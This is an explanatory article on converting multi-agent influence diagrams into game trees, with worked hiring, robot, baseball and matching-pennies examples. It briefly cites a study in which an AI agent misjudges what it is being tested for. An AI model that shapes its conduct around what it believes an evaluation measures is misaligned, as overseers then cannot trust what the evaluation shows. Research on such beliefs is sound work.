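# Converting a graphical game into a game tree: information sets, perfect recall and tree size

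## Two ways to draw the same game

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several decision-makers, called players, make choices, and each player's outcome depends on everyone's choices and often on luck. When the choices come one after another and players see only part of what has happened, a description in words soon gets hard to follow. Game theorists therefore draw such games, in two main ways.

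The older drawing is the game tree, or extensive-form game. It begins at a single point, the root, and branches at every move, so each possible course of play is a path of its own. The newer drawing is a network of variables: one for each chance event, one for each decision and one for each payoff, with arrows between them. Its technical name is multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. A mechanical procedure unfolds a network into a tree. People use it because much of the classical theory of sequential games, and established software such as the solver Gambit, works on trees. The cost is size, since the tree can have exponentially more nodes than the network has variables. (The phrase "graphical game" also names the undirected networks of Kearns, Littman and Singh, in which each node is a player and an edge joins two players who interact, and which are a different object.)

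### A worker, a firm and a degree

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains both drawings with a small hiring game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, and then a firm decides whether to offer a job. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff, and lowers it more if the worker is lazy. The firm wants to hire hard workers, but the only input to its automated hiring system is whether the applicant went to university.

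Three variables describe a play of this game. T is the worker's temperament, 1 for hard-working and 0 for lazy, each with probability 1/2. D1 is the worker's decision, 1 for university and 0 for none. D2 is the firm's decision, 1 for a job offer and 0 for a rejection. The payoffs are U1 for the worker and U2 for the firm:

U1 = 5·D2 − T·D1 − 2·D1·(1 − T)

U2 = 3·T·D2 − 2·(1 − T)·D2 − (1 − D2)·T

A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker and loses 2 from hiring a lazy one. It loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away, because it has missed an opportunity. The game has three variables with two values each, so there are eight possible plays.

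| Temperament (T) | University (D1) | Job offer (D2) | Worker gets (U1) | Firm gets (U2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | yes | yes | 4 | 3 |
| hard-working | yes | no | −1 | −1 |
| hard-working | no | yes | 5 | 3 |
| hard-working | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| lazy | yes | yes | 3 | −2 |
| lazy | yes | no | −2 | 0 |
| lazy | no | yes | 5 | −2 |
| lazy | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The table has everything about the payoffs and nothing about who knows what. That second part is where the two drawings differ most.

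### The network

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, define the network as a directed graph without cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Its nodes are variables of three kinds. Chance variables are moves by nature, such as T. Decision variables have values that a player chooses. Utility variables are real-valued and represent payoffs. Each decision or utility variable belongs to one player, no arrow may leave a utility variable, and a player with several utility variables receives their sum.

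An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y. If Y is a chance or utility variable, the arrow stands for dependence, meaning that the probabilities of Y, or the size of the payoff, may vary with the value of X. If Y is a decision, the arrow stands for observation, meaning that the player sees the value of X before choosing Y. When making that choice, the player knows only the values of Y's parents. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses full lines for dependence and dotted lines for observation.

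The hiring game has five variables and seven arrows. T has arrows to D1, because the worker knows their own temperament, and to both payoffs, U1 and U2. D1 has arrows to D2, because the firm sees whether the applicant has a degree, and to U1. D2 has arrows to U1 and U2.

The network has no arrow from T to D2 because the firm cannot see temperament, although it cares about it. There is also no arrow from D1 to U2, because the firm sees the degree but has no interest in it for its own sake. A missing arrow into a decision rules out only direct observation, however. If hard workers go to university more often than lazy ones, a degree is still evidence about temperament, and the main question in the game is how good that evidence is.

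The first example in Koller and Milch's paper has more of these gaps in knowledge. Alice wants a view of the ocean from her planned patio, and considers poisoning the tree in Bob's yard that blocks it. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he may call a tree doctor. When Alice later decides whether to build the patio, she knows whether the doctor came but cannot observe the tree's health directly. In the graph, arrows run into each decision only from what the player has observed before making it.

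The game also needs probabilities and payoffs, which the drawing does not show. Every chance variable has a conditional probability table with one line for each combination of its parents' values. Each line gives the probabilities of the variable's own values. T has no parents, so its table is a single line with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2. In a second game from the 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues, a warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly, and something may break. Breakage is a chance variable whose parent is the robot's speed, so its table has two lines. The probability of breakage is 1/3 if the robot moves quickly and 0 if it moves slowly. Utility variables need a payoff for each combination of their parents' values, and the two formulas above give those payoffs.

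Decision variables come with no conditional probability table. Instead, the player chooses a decision rule, which has the same form as such a table and gives a probability distribution over the options for each decision context. A decision context is one assignment of values to the decision's parents. The worker's decision has two contexts, hard-working and lazy, and the firm's also has two, degree and no degree. One decision rule for the firm is "offer a job to every graduate, and to others with probability 4/5".

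A deterministic rule picks one option for each context, without randomizing. For a decision with d options and n parents of two values each, *Multiagent Decision Networks*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, gives 2ⁿ contexts and therefore d raised to the power 2ⁿ deterministic rules. The firm has d = 2 and n = 1, so it has four deterministic rules. With five such parents, it would have more than four billion.

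Once every decision has a rule, nothing in the network is open any more, and it has become a Bayesian network, the standard graphical model of a joint probability distribution. Write π1 for the worker's rule and π2 for the firm's. The probability of a play is then a product with one factor per variable:

Pr(T, D1, D2) = Pr(T) · π1(D1 | T) · π2(D2 | D1)

The utility variables add no factor here, since T, D1 and D2 determine the payoffs. Suppose the worker goes to university exactly when hard-working, and the firm hires exactly the graduates. Then only two plays have positive probability, and each has probability 1/2. In one, a hard-working graduate gets the job, and the payoffs are 4 for the worker and 3 for the firm. In the other, a lazy non-graduate does not get the job, and both payoffs are 0. The worker's expected payoff is therefore 2 and the firm's is 3/2.

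### The tree

Hammond and colleagues explain that a node in a game tree defines what happens only after the particular path that leads to it, whereas a variable in a network defines what happens in any context. Each inner node is a move by a player or by chance. The edges that leave a chance node carry probabilities, and the edges that leave a player's node are that player's options. Each leaf carries one payoff for each player.

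In the tree for the hiring game, the root is a chance node with two branches, hard-working and lazy. Each branch leads to a node where the worker chooses whether to go to university. Each of the four resulting paths leads to a node where the firm hires or rejects, so the tree has eight leaves, one for each row of the table above. The firm's decision, which was the single variable D2, is now four nodes.

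If the tree had only nodes and branches, the firm would know which of its four nodes it was at, and so would know the worker's temperament. To show that the firm lacks this knowledge, the tree groups nodes into information sets. An information set is a set of nodes at which the same player moves and which that player cannot tell apart. Diagrams usually mark it with a dotted line between the nodes. All nodes in an information set must offer the same options, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by their options. The firm has two information sets of two nodes each, one for applicants with a degree and one for applicants without. In each set, one node follows "hard-working" and the other follows "lazy". Each of the worker's two nodes has its own information set, because the worker knows their own temperament.

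The network shows the firm's ignorance with one missing arrow, while the tree shows it with two dotted lines. The firm's indifference to the degree is harder to see in the tree, because a reader has to compare the payoffs at the leaves pair by pair to see that, for a given temperament and hiring decision, the firm gets the same payoff with or without a degree.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A player's strategy in a tree must cover every information set of that player, including ones that play may never reach. The economists Foo and Schipper distinguish two kinds of randomized strategy by when the player randomizes. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete deterministic plan at random before play begins and then follows it. With a behavior strategy, the player randomizes separately at each information set when play reaches it.

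The worker has four complete plans: always go to university, never go, go only if hard-working, and go only if lazy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each plan. A behavior strategy consists of two numbers, the probability of going if hard-working and the probability of going if lazy. For example, the worker could use a mixed strategy by tossing one fair coin to choose between "always" and "never", or a behavior strategy by tossing a fair coin at whichever information set is reached. The worker moves only once in any play, so each outcome has the same probability under both strategies. In games where a player moves several times, this equivalence depends on perfect recall, which means that players never forget their earlier moves or anything they knew when making them. A set of decision rules in the network corresponds to a behavior strategy because each decision rule also randomizes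 separately in each context.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Formally, for every player i and every other strategy s′ᵢ open to that player,

EUᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

where EUᵢ is the player's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the others. The definition reads the same for either drawing.

The pair of rules from the calculation above, in which only hard workers go to university and only graduates get jobs, is not an equilibrium, though it looks sensible. A lazy worker who follows it gets 0, but one who went to university would get the job and end up with 5 − 2 = 3.

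Hammond and colleagues list three kinds of equilibrium for the game when the worker's two temperaments are equally likely. In one, the worker never goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree. The firm could then treat graduates in any way, because getting a job without having to study is already the worker's best outcome. In another, the worker always goes to university, and the firm hires graduates and would hire a non-graduate with probability at most 3/5. Above that limit, a lazy worker would stop going, because studying gives him 3 and not studying gives him five times the probability of being hired without a degree.

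In the last kind, both the worker and the firm randomize. A lazy worker never goes to university, and a hard-working one goes with probability 1/2. The firm hires every graduate and hires others with probability 4/5. A hard worker then expects 4 either way (5 − 1 with a degree, 5 × 4/5 without), so going with probability 1/2 is as good as any other choice. For the firm, an applicant without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/3, and hiring and rejecting both give an expected payoff of −1/3.

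The worker's expected payoff is 5 if nobody studies, 4 in the equilibrium with randomization and 7/2 if everybody studies. The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all three cases, so at these odds even a partly informative degree does not raise it.

All of this assumes that the players know the game they are in, including the payoffs and the 1/2. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that a network assumes all players share correct beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs. In their example, a human tests an AI agent for honesty, but the agent believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. An ordinary network cannot represent that kind of mistake, so they extend the formalism to include it.

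### Where the drawings come from

Harold Kuhn gave the game tree its general form in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953), extending a 1928 definition by John von Neumann. He justified the tree by arguing that a geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information".

The network comes from decision analysis, which has a single decision-maker and where the corresponding tree is a decision tree. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and recall that one diagram replaced awkward manipulations of trees. The literature gives different dates for their founding paper. It circulated as a technical report from 1981, Koller and Milch cite it under 1984, and according to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, it had never appeared in the archival literature until the journal *Decision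 Analysis* decided to print it. Jensen and Nielsen (2012) add that the diagram began as a compact representation of symmetric decision trees, those in which every path passes through the same variables in the same order. The diagram was therefore closely tied to the tree from the start, and in 1988 Judea Pearl described a way to convert it back into one.

Koller and Milch added further players in 2001. In the journal version, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003), they complain that the traditional forms of a game "obscure much of the structure of real-world games". They describe their procedure for converting the network back to a tree as a straightforward extension of Pearl's, but it must also produce information sets because the players in a game usually know different things.

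## Building the tree step by step

The procedure starts from a finite network with probability tables and payoffs but no decision rules. Koller and Milch describe it in a few paragraphs, which can be divided into six steps.

1. Choose the splitting set, meaning the variables on which the tree will branch. It has to contain every decision and every parent of a decision.
2. Put the splitting set in a topological order, so that each variable comes after all its ancestors in the network.
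3. Branch on the first variable at the root, on the second at each of the root's children, and so on, with one branch for each value. A node for a decision belongs to the player who makes it, and every other inner node belongs to chance.
4. Label each node with the values along the path from the root to that node.
5. Give each branch of a chance node its probability, given the node's label.
6. Give each leaf the expected payoff of every player, given the leaf's label.

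The labels also determine the information sets. Two nodes for the same decision go into the same set when their labels agree on that decision's parents. Steps 3 and 4 are just bookkeeping, but the other steps need some justification.

### Which variables to branch on

If a player sees a chance variable before deciding, the player's choice may depend on its value, so the tree needs a separate branch for each value. If nobody sees it before deciding, it can stay out of the tree, and the payoffs at the leaves are averaged over its possible values.

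In Koller and Milch's example, Alice may poison Bob's tree to get a view of the ocean. The story has five two-way variables: whether Alice poisons the tree, whether it gets sick, whether Bob calls a tree doctor, whether Alice builds her patio, and whether the tree dies over the winter. Bob sees whether the tree is sick before he decides about the doctor, so sickness belongs in the splitting set. The tree's death can be left out because it happens too late to inform any decision. The game tree therefore branches on four variables and has 16 leaves. Branching on the death as well would give 32.

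Leaving out a variable that some player does observe would break the construction. Suppose the modeler dropped temperament from the hiring game and branched only on the worker's decision and the firm's. The firm's payoff at the leaf "university, job offer" would then be

3 · Pr(hard-working | university) − 2 · Pr(lazy | university)

Those probabilities depend on which workers go to university, and therefore on the worker's strategy. A leaf's payoff must be the same whatever strategies the players choose, so no single number can be written there. The worker would also have one node instead of two, so they could not base their choice on their temperament.

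Adding more chance variables than necessary makes the tree larger but does no other harm. According to Hammond and colleagues (2021), the modeler can branch on all chance and decision variables, which records the network's structure, or only on the decisions and their parents, which reduces the computation needed to find equilibria. Their software builds the smaller tree and passes it to the solver Gambit. They warn that this tree may not contain enough information to recover the original network.

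### Finding an order

To put the variables in topological order, the modeler repeatedly picks a variable with no parents, adds it to a list, and deletes it and its arrows from the network. A finite network without cycles always has such a variable. If every variable had a parent, one could walk backwards along the arrows forever, and in a finite network that walk would eventually revisit a variable, which would make a cycle. Once every variable is listed, the modeler removes those that are not in the splitting set.

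Variables should be removed only after the whole network has been ordered, because one variable can influence another through a variable that the tree omits. If a decision D affects a hidden variable H, and H affects an observed signal S, then D must come before S even though no arrow joins them.

Suppose two shops each set a price after seeing the other's. The diagram has an arrow from each decision to the other, so step 2 would have to place each before the other. No order can do that, so the tree can't be built. The shops couldn't move in sequence either, because each would have to wait for the other. The definition of the network rules out such cycles.

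Simultaneous decisions cause no trouble, because neither player observes the other and so no arrow connects their decisions. The modeler can put either decision first and use information sets to hide it from the player who comes second. The players' reasoning can also be circular without causing trouble. In the hiring game, the worker would like to know the firm's hiring rule and the firm would like to know which workers study, but the arrows still run one way, from temperament to the worker's decision and from there to the firm's.

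When players move simultaneously, one network can have several trees. Gal and Pfeffer (2008) give an example from baseball in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*. Alice manages the team at bat and decides whether a runner should try to steal a base. At the same moment Bob, who manages the pitching team, decides whether to call a pitch-out, which makes a stealing runner easier to throw out but has a drawback. Both managers know which team is leading, so the lead comes first in the order. Either manager can come next, which gives two different trees. With three simultaneous movers there would be six. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the output of their procedure as a set of trees, one for each possible order.

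A variable's position in the tree therefore doesn't reliably show when it happens. Bob's decision may appear below Alice's even though they act at the same time, and a chance event may appear below decisions that the players make after it, as long as none of those decisions depends on it.

The construction proves that every finite network has at least one tree, because every finite network has a topological order, the branching stops once that order runs out, and the numbers in steps 5 and 6 are well defined, for reasons given below. It does not show that the tree is unique or small. The tree is symmetric because step 3 puts the same variables in the same order on every path. This fits the description in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011), where the network is a compact representation of "a certain type of extensive-form game".

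### Probabilities for the chance branches

Step 5 requires the probability that a chance variable C takes the value c, given the node's label n. This looks circular at first because n may include the players' decisions, and the network has no probabilities for decisions until the players have chosen their rules.

In Koller and Milch's solution, the modeler fills in any decision rules that give every option a positive probability in every decision context. Game theorists call this a fully mixed strategy profile. It turns the network into a Bayesian network, in which the modeler can calculate the conditional probability. The result is the same whichever fully mixed profile the modeler chooses.

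To see why, write the conditional probability as a ratio:

Pr(c | n) = Pr(c, n) / Pr(n)

The numerator and denominator are both sums over the possible values of all the variables that n does not fix, and each term is a product with one factor per variable.

For a decision D already on the path, the factor is the probability that the player chooses d given the values of D's parents. The parents belong to the splitting set and come before D, so the label fixes their values as well as d. The factor is therefore the same in every term of the numerator and denominator, and it cancels.

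If a decision D is still to come, neither C nor any variable in the label can be a descendant of D, because D would then have come earlier in the order. So neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio involves D or its descendants, and the factors for D and its descendants sum to 1 and drop out.

The first half of this argument is also the only reason for requiring positive probabilities, since a factor of zero cannot cancel. In the warehouse game from the 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues, a robot that moves quickly breaks something with probability 1/3. If it moves quickly with probability x, then

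Pr(broken | quick) = (x · 1/3) / x = 1/3

This holds for x = 0.01 and for x = 0.99. For x = 0 the ratio is 0/0, so the tree would have no probability for breakage after a quick move, even though the robot can make one. The simplest safe choice is to give all options of a decision equal probability.

Step 6 works for the same reason. At a leaf, every decision is on the path together with its parents, so the players' rules cancel again. The payoff of player i at a leaf with label n is

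uᵢ(n) = Σ_U Σ_pa U(pa) · Pr(pa | n)

The outer sum runs over the player's utility variables, and the inner sum runs over the possible values pa of each utility variable's parents. If the label already fixes all those parents, no averaging is needed and the modeler just looks up the payoff. The two papers by Hammond and colleagues differ slightly here. The 2021 appendix gives each leaf the payoffs recorded in its full label, which assumes that the tree branches on everything relevant. The 2023 appendix uses the expected payoff, as Koller and Milch originally did.

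Averaging at the leaves does not change the game strategically, because the players care about expected payoffs and none of them sees the omitted variable before deciding.

Some combinations of values are impossible whatever the players do. In the baseball game, a runner who stays on base cannot be thrown out while stealing, and Gal and Pfeffer leave the payoffs for that case blank. Hammond and colleagues delete every chance branch with probability 0, along with everything below it, so the tree does not need those payoffs. If Alice's team is leading, there are eight combinations of whether the runner tries to steal, whether there is a pitchout and whether the runner is thrown out. The deletion removes the two in which the runner is thrown out without trying to steal.

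The smaller splitting set removes the thrown-out variable, because neither manager sees it before deciding. This leaves four leaves when Alice's team leads. If the runner tries to steal and Bob calls a pitch-out, the runner is out with probability 0.8, which is worth −60 to Alice, and safe with probability 0.2, which is worth 110. Her payoff at that leaf is therefore 0.8 · (−60) + 0.2 · 110 = −26. Without a pitch-out, the runner is out with probability 0.6, which is worth −80, so her payoff is 0.6 · (−80) + 0.4 · 110 = −4. If the runner stays put, Alice gets 10 with a pitch-out and 0 without one. Bob's payoffs are the negatives of Alice's.

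### When looking up the table is not enough

In many games step 5 needs no calculation. Temperament in the hiring game has no parents, so its two branches each get probability 1/2 straight from its table. The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues turns this into a general formula. They start with the probability given the whole label, as Koller and Milch do, then simplify it to the probability given only the values of the variable's parents, reasoning that a variable's table depends on nothing else. The 2023 paper repeats the simplification.

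The shortcut is correct when all the variable's parents are on the path, which is guaranteed if the tree branches on every chance and decision variable. If it branches only on decisions and their parents, an observed variable can have an unobserved parent that is not on the path. The label then doesn't determine which row of the table to use, and the modeler has to do probabilistic inference.

A small one-player example shows the difference. A hidden cause T is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Two signals, S1 and S2, each match T with probability 4/5, independently given T. The player sees both signals and then decides whether to bet that T is 1. The payoff is 1 for a correct bet, -1 for a wrong bet and 0 for not betting. The arrows run from T to both signals, from the signals to the decision, and from T and the decision to the payoff. The smallest splitting set contains S1, S2 and the decision,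 but not T.

At the root, S1 is 1 with probability 1/2. At the node with the label S1 = 1, the signal has already made T = 1 more likely, with probability 4/5 instead of 1/2. The probability that the second signal is also 1 is therefore

Pr(S2 = 1 | S1 = 1) = 4/5 · 4/5 + 1/5 · 1/5 = 17/25 = 0.68

After S1 = 0, the probability that S2 = 1 is 1/5 · 4/5 + 4/5 · 1/5 = 8/25 = 0.32. Neither this number nor the one after S1 = 1 is in the table for S2, which contains only 4/5 and 1/5. The label contains no parents of S2, so conditioning only on the parents in the label would give 1/2 at both nodes and wrongly make the two signals independent.

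The mistake changes the game's value. Suppose the player bets only when both signals are 1. Given those signals, T is 1 with probability 16/17, so the leaf for betting has an expected payoff of 16/17 − 1/17 = 15/17. In the correct tree, both signals are 1 with probability 1/2 · 0.68 = 0.34, so the plan's expected payoff is 0.34 · 15/17 = 0.30. With 1/2 on the second branch instead of 0.68, the probability would be 0.25 and the plan's expected payoff would be about 0.22.

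The modeler can avoid the error in two ways. One is to calculate the probabilities by inference, as Koller and Milch prescribe, and keep a tree with eight leaves. The other is to add T to the splitting set, at the front of the order. Every probability then comes directly from a table, but the tree has 16 leaves and needs information sets to hide T from the player. Inference is quick in a network this small but can be slow in a large one with many interconnected variables.

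### The hiring game in full

In the hiring game the two splitting sets are the same. D1 and D2 are decisions, and T is a parent of D1, so the tree branches on all three. The arrows from T to D1 and from D1 to D2 allow only one order, so there is only one possible tree.

Branching in that order produces the familiar 15-node tree, with one chance node at the root, two nodes for the worker, four for the firm and eight leaves.

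Every leaf label gives the values of T, D1 and D2, the only variables the payoffs depend on. Step 6 therefore requires no averaging, and the modeler just substitutes these values into the two payoff formulas given earlier. In the table below, the worker's three terms are the value of a job, the loss from studying if hard-working and the loss from studying if lazy. The firm's three terms are the gain from hiring a hard worker, the loss from hiring a lazy one and the loss from turning a hard worker away.

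| Leaf label (T, D1, D2) | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 | (4, 3) |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 | (−1, −1) |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5 − 0 − 0 = 5 | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 | (5, 3) |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 | (0, −1) |
| 0, 1, 1 | 5 − 0 − 2 = 3 | 0 − 2 − 0 = −2 | (3, −2) |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 − 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | (−2, 0) |
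| 0, 0, 1 | 5 − 0 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 2 − 0 = −2 | (5, −2) |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | (0, 0) |

The equilibrium in which both sides randomize makes a good test of the finished tree. There, lazy workers never go to university and hard-working ones go with probability 1/2, while the firm hires every graduate and hires others with probability 4/5. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 1/4 for the leaf (1, 1, 1), 1/5 for (1, 0, 1), 1/20 for (1, 0, 0), 2/5 for (0, 0, 1) and 1/10 for (0, 0, 0). Play never reaches the other three leaves. The worker's expected payoff is

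1/4 · 4 + 1/5 · 5 + 2/5 · 5 = 4

and the firm's is

1/4 · 3 + 1/5 · 3 − 1/20 · 1 − 2/5 · 2 = 1/2

Both match the payoffs found earlier from the network. This checks only one profile, and proving that the network and the tree always agree takes a general argument about all profiles.

### The warehouse robots, with breakage summed out

The warehouse game shows what happens when the tree omits a variable. Robot one fulfills orders and can move quickly or slowly. Robot two keeps the warehouse tidy, and it sees how robot one moves before deciding whether to patrol. On a patrol, robot two repairs anything broken but gets in robot one's way with probability 1/2.

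Robot one receives 5 for completing an order quickly and 2 for completing it slowly, and it loses 3 if it breaks something. Robot two receives 6 if everything is in good repair at the end, and it loses 1 for patrolling. The published example omits the payoff for an obstructed robot, but the paper's later calculations fit a total of 0, with no reward for the order and no penalty for breakage.

The network has two decisions, D1 for speed and D2 for patrolling, and one chance variable, B for breakage. Robot two sees robot one's speed but not whether anything is broken, so B is not a parent of any decision. The smallest splitting set is D1 and D2.

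It helps to look at the larger tree first. If the modeler branches on B as well, there are 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 leaves. B can go before or after D2 in the order, because neither influences the other. Two of the leaves combine a slow move with a breakage, and they disappear because that has probability 0. Six remain:

| Speed | Patrol | Broken | Probability of this value of B | Robot one | Robot two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
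| quick | yes | yes | 1/3 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · (5 − 3) = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| quick | yes | no | 2/3 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 5 = 5/2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| quick | no | yes | 1/3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |
| quick | no | no | 2/3 | 5 | 6 |
| slow | yes | no | 1 | 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 2 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| slow | no | no | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The network has no variable for obstruction, so even the larger tree averages over whether it happens. The "Broken" column refers to the moment before any repair, so robot two still gets its 6 after patrolling.

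To sum out B, the modeler merges the leaves that differ only in B and weights their payoffs by the probabilities:

- Quick, patrol: robot one gets 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 5/2 = 2, and robot two gets 5. The pair is (2, 5).
- Quick, no patrol: robot one gets 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 5 = 4, and robot two gets 1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 6 = 4. The pair is (4, 4).
- Slow, patrol: there is only one leaf to carry over, with the pair (1, 5).
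- Slow, no patrol: again there is only one leaf, with the pair (2, 6).

The assumption about obstruction affects the first of these calculations. If an obstructed robot were still penalised for breakages, robot one's expected payoff after a quick move and a patrol would be 5/2 − 1 = 3/2, rather than the 2 that Hammond and colleagues use.

The reduced tree has seven nodes, four of them leaves, while the unpruned tree with B has fifteen nodes, eight of them leaves. The reduced tree is also easier to solve by hand. After a quick move, robot two gets 5 for patrolling and 4 for staying put, so it patrols. After a slow move, it gets 5 for patrolling and 6 for staying put, so it stays put. Robot one expects these choices and gets 2 at either speed, so it is indifferent between them.

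## How information sets record what a player does not see

Robot two could choose node by node in the warehouse tree because it sees how fast robot one moves. Most players see less than that, and the rule that Koller and Milch use to form information sets records what they miss. Two nodes belong to the same set if and only if

- both are nodes for the same decision D, and
- their labels agree on the value of every parent of D.

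Both directions of the "if and only if" are necessary. If the modeler put two nodes that agree on D's parents in different information sets, the player could act on something they had not observed. Merging two nodes that disagree on a parent would force the player to ignore something they had observed.

Hammond and colleagues (2021) write the rule as an equivalence relation, so every decision node belongs to exactly one information set. All nodes in a set offer the same options, since the options are the possible values of D. The rule never groups nodes for different decisions, so players always know which decision they are making, even when they know nothing else.

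### From decision contexts to information sets

The label of each node for D fixes the values of D's parents, so the label contains exactly one decision context. Two nodes for D share an information set exactly when they have the same context, so D has one information set for each context that appears in the tree.

Whether every context gets an information set depends on how the modeler treats impossible events. Koller and Milch keep all branches, so their information sets correspond one-to-one with contexts, and Gal and Pfeffer state the same correspondence. Hammond and colleagues (2023) delete chance branches with probability 0, so only feasible contexts have an information set. Suppose the baseball game continued, and Alice had to decide whether to change her tactics after seeing whether her runner tried to steal and whether he was out. Her decision would have four contexts, but a runner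 who stays on base can't be out stealing, so she would have three information sets after the deletion.

The correspondence also explains what a missing arrow does. An arrow from a variable X to D makes X part of the context, so it splits D's information sets according to the value of X. Removing the arrow merges them again. In the hiring game, the modeler can change the arrows into the firm's decision and leave everything else alone:

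| What the firm observes | Firm's information sets | Firm's expected payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| temperament and degree | four sets of one node | 3/2 |
| temperament only | two sets of two nodes, one for hard workers and one for lazy ones | 3/2 |
| degree only (the original game) | two sets of two nodes, one for graduates and one for non-graduates | 1/2 |
| nothing | one set of four nodes | 1/2 |

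The branches and the payoffs at the eight leaves are the same in every row, and only the dotted lines differ. A firm that sees temperament hires every hard worker and no lazy one, so its expected payoff is 1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 0 = 3/2. A firm that sees nothing has to treat everyone alike. Hiring everyone gives it 1/2 · 3 − 1/2 · 2 = 1/2, which is better than the −1/2 it gets from rejecting everyone.

In every row, the worker has two information sets of one node each, because the arrow from temperament to the worker's decision is always present.

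A missing arrow does not always produce an information set with more than one node, however. Robot two never sees whether anything is broken. If the modeler puts breakage before the patrol decision, robot two has two nodes after a quick move, "broken" and "not broken", in the same information set. If the modeler puts breakage after the patrol decision or averages it out, robot two has only one node after a quick move, because the tree has not branched on breakage by that point. Robot two knows equally little in all these trees and has two information sets in each, one for each speed.

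### Simultaneous moves and matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's choice. A player called Even wins the other's penny if the two match, and a player called Odd wins if they differ. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is −1.

The network has two decisions and two payoffs. Each decision has an arrow to both payoffs, and there is no arrow between the decisions. A tree can't place the two decisions symmetrically, because one of them has to be at the root.

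Suppose the modeler puts Even first. Even has one node, with branches for heads and tails, and Odd has a node at the end of each branch. Odd's decision has no parents, so the two labels have nothing to disagree about and the rule puts both nodes in one information set. If Odd goes first instead, Odd has the single node at the root and Even has the set of two. With the heads branch always drawn on the left, the four leaves appear in these positions:

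| Even's penny | Odd's penny | Position when Even is first | Position when Odd is first | Payoffs (Even, Odd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| heads | tails | 2 | 3 | (−1, 1) |
| tails | heads | 3 | 2 | (−1, 1) |
| tails | tails | 4 | 4 | (1, −1) |

The two middle leaves have changed places, and nothing else about the outcomes has changed. The strategies are the same too. Each player has one information set in either tree, so a behavior strategy is just a probability of playing heads. Call it p for Even and q for Odd. The leaf with two heads then has probability p · q in both trees, and similarly for the other leaves. Even's expected payoff is

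pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and Odd's is the negative of that. Nothing in the formula depends on who comes first. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2, since a player who favored one side of the coin would give the other player a sure way to profit.

Without the information set, the player who comes second in the tree would know the first player's choice and would win every time. Even would get −1 if the tree started with Even and 1 if it started with Odd, so the modeler's arbitrary choice of who goes first would determine the winner.

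If n players move without observing one another, and no chain of arrows connects their decisions, the modeler can arrange those decisions in n! = n · (n − 1) · … · 1 orders. This gives 120 possible trees for five players and more than 3.6 million for ten. The number is higher if the game has other variables that can change places.

All these trees describe the same game, because the modeler can turn any permitted order into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbors. Two neighbors can swap only if neither is an ancestor of the other in the network, so every decision keeps the same parents and therefore the same contexts. Every play also keeps its probability and payoffs. A swap does change how many nodes an information set contains, because a player placed later has more hidden moves above them. In the baseball game, if one of the two teams must be leading, putting Alice before Bob gives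 her two information sets with one node each and gives Bob two sets with two nodes each. Putting Bob first reverses these sizes.

### Why the order is not a timeline

Because the order of decisions in the tree is partly arbitrary, a decision can appear above one that was made days earlier. Suppose two companies submit sealed bids for a contract, one on Monday and one on Friday, and the Friday bidder learns nothing about Monday's bid. The network has no arrow between the bids, just as if they were submitted at the same instant, so the modeler may put Friday's bid at the root. In game theory, moves are "simultaneous" if neither player sees the other's move before choosing, even if they choose at different times.

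Hammond and colleagues (2023) note that people usually read a game tree as a description of what players know when they decide, not of time or causation. In a single tree, some variables come first because others depend on them, and some come first only because the modeler had to choose an order. Telling these cases apart requires comparing all the permitted trees. X comes before Y in every tree exactly when a chain of arrows leads from X to Y in the network. If their order varies from tree to tree, it was only the modeler's choice.

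### Partial observation in the Tree Killer game

In matching pennies the players see nothing of each other's moves. Koller and Milch's story of Alice's patio, which they call the Tree Killer example, is more typical because each player sees part of what has happened. Its variables, apart from the payoffs, have these parents:

- Alice's decision to poison the tree has no parents.
- The tree's sickness depends on the poisoning.
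- Bob's decision to call a tree doctor has one parent, the tree's sickness.
- Alice's decision to build the patio has two parents, the poisoning and the doctor's visit.
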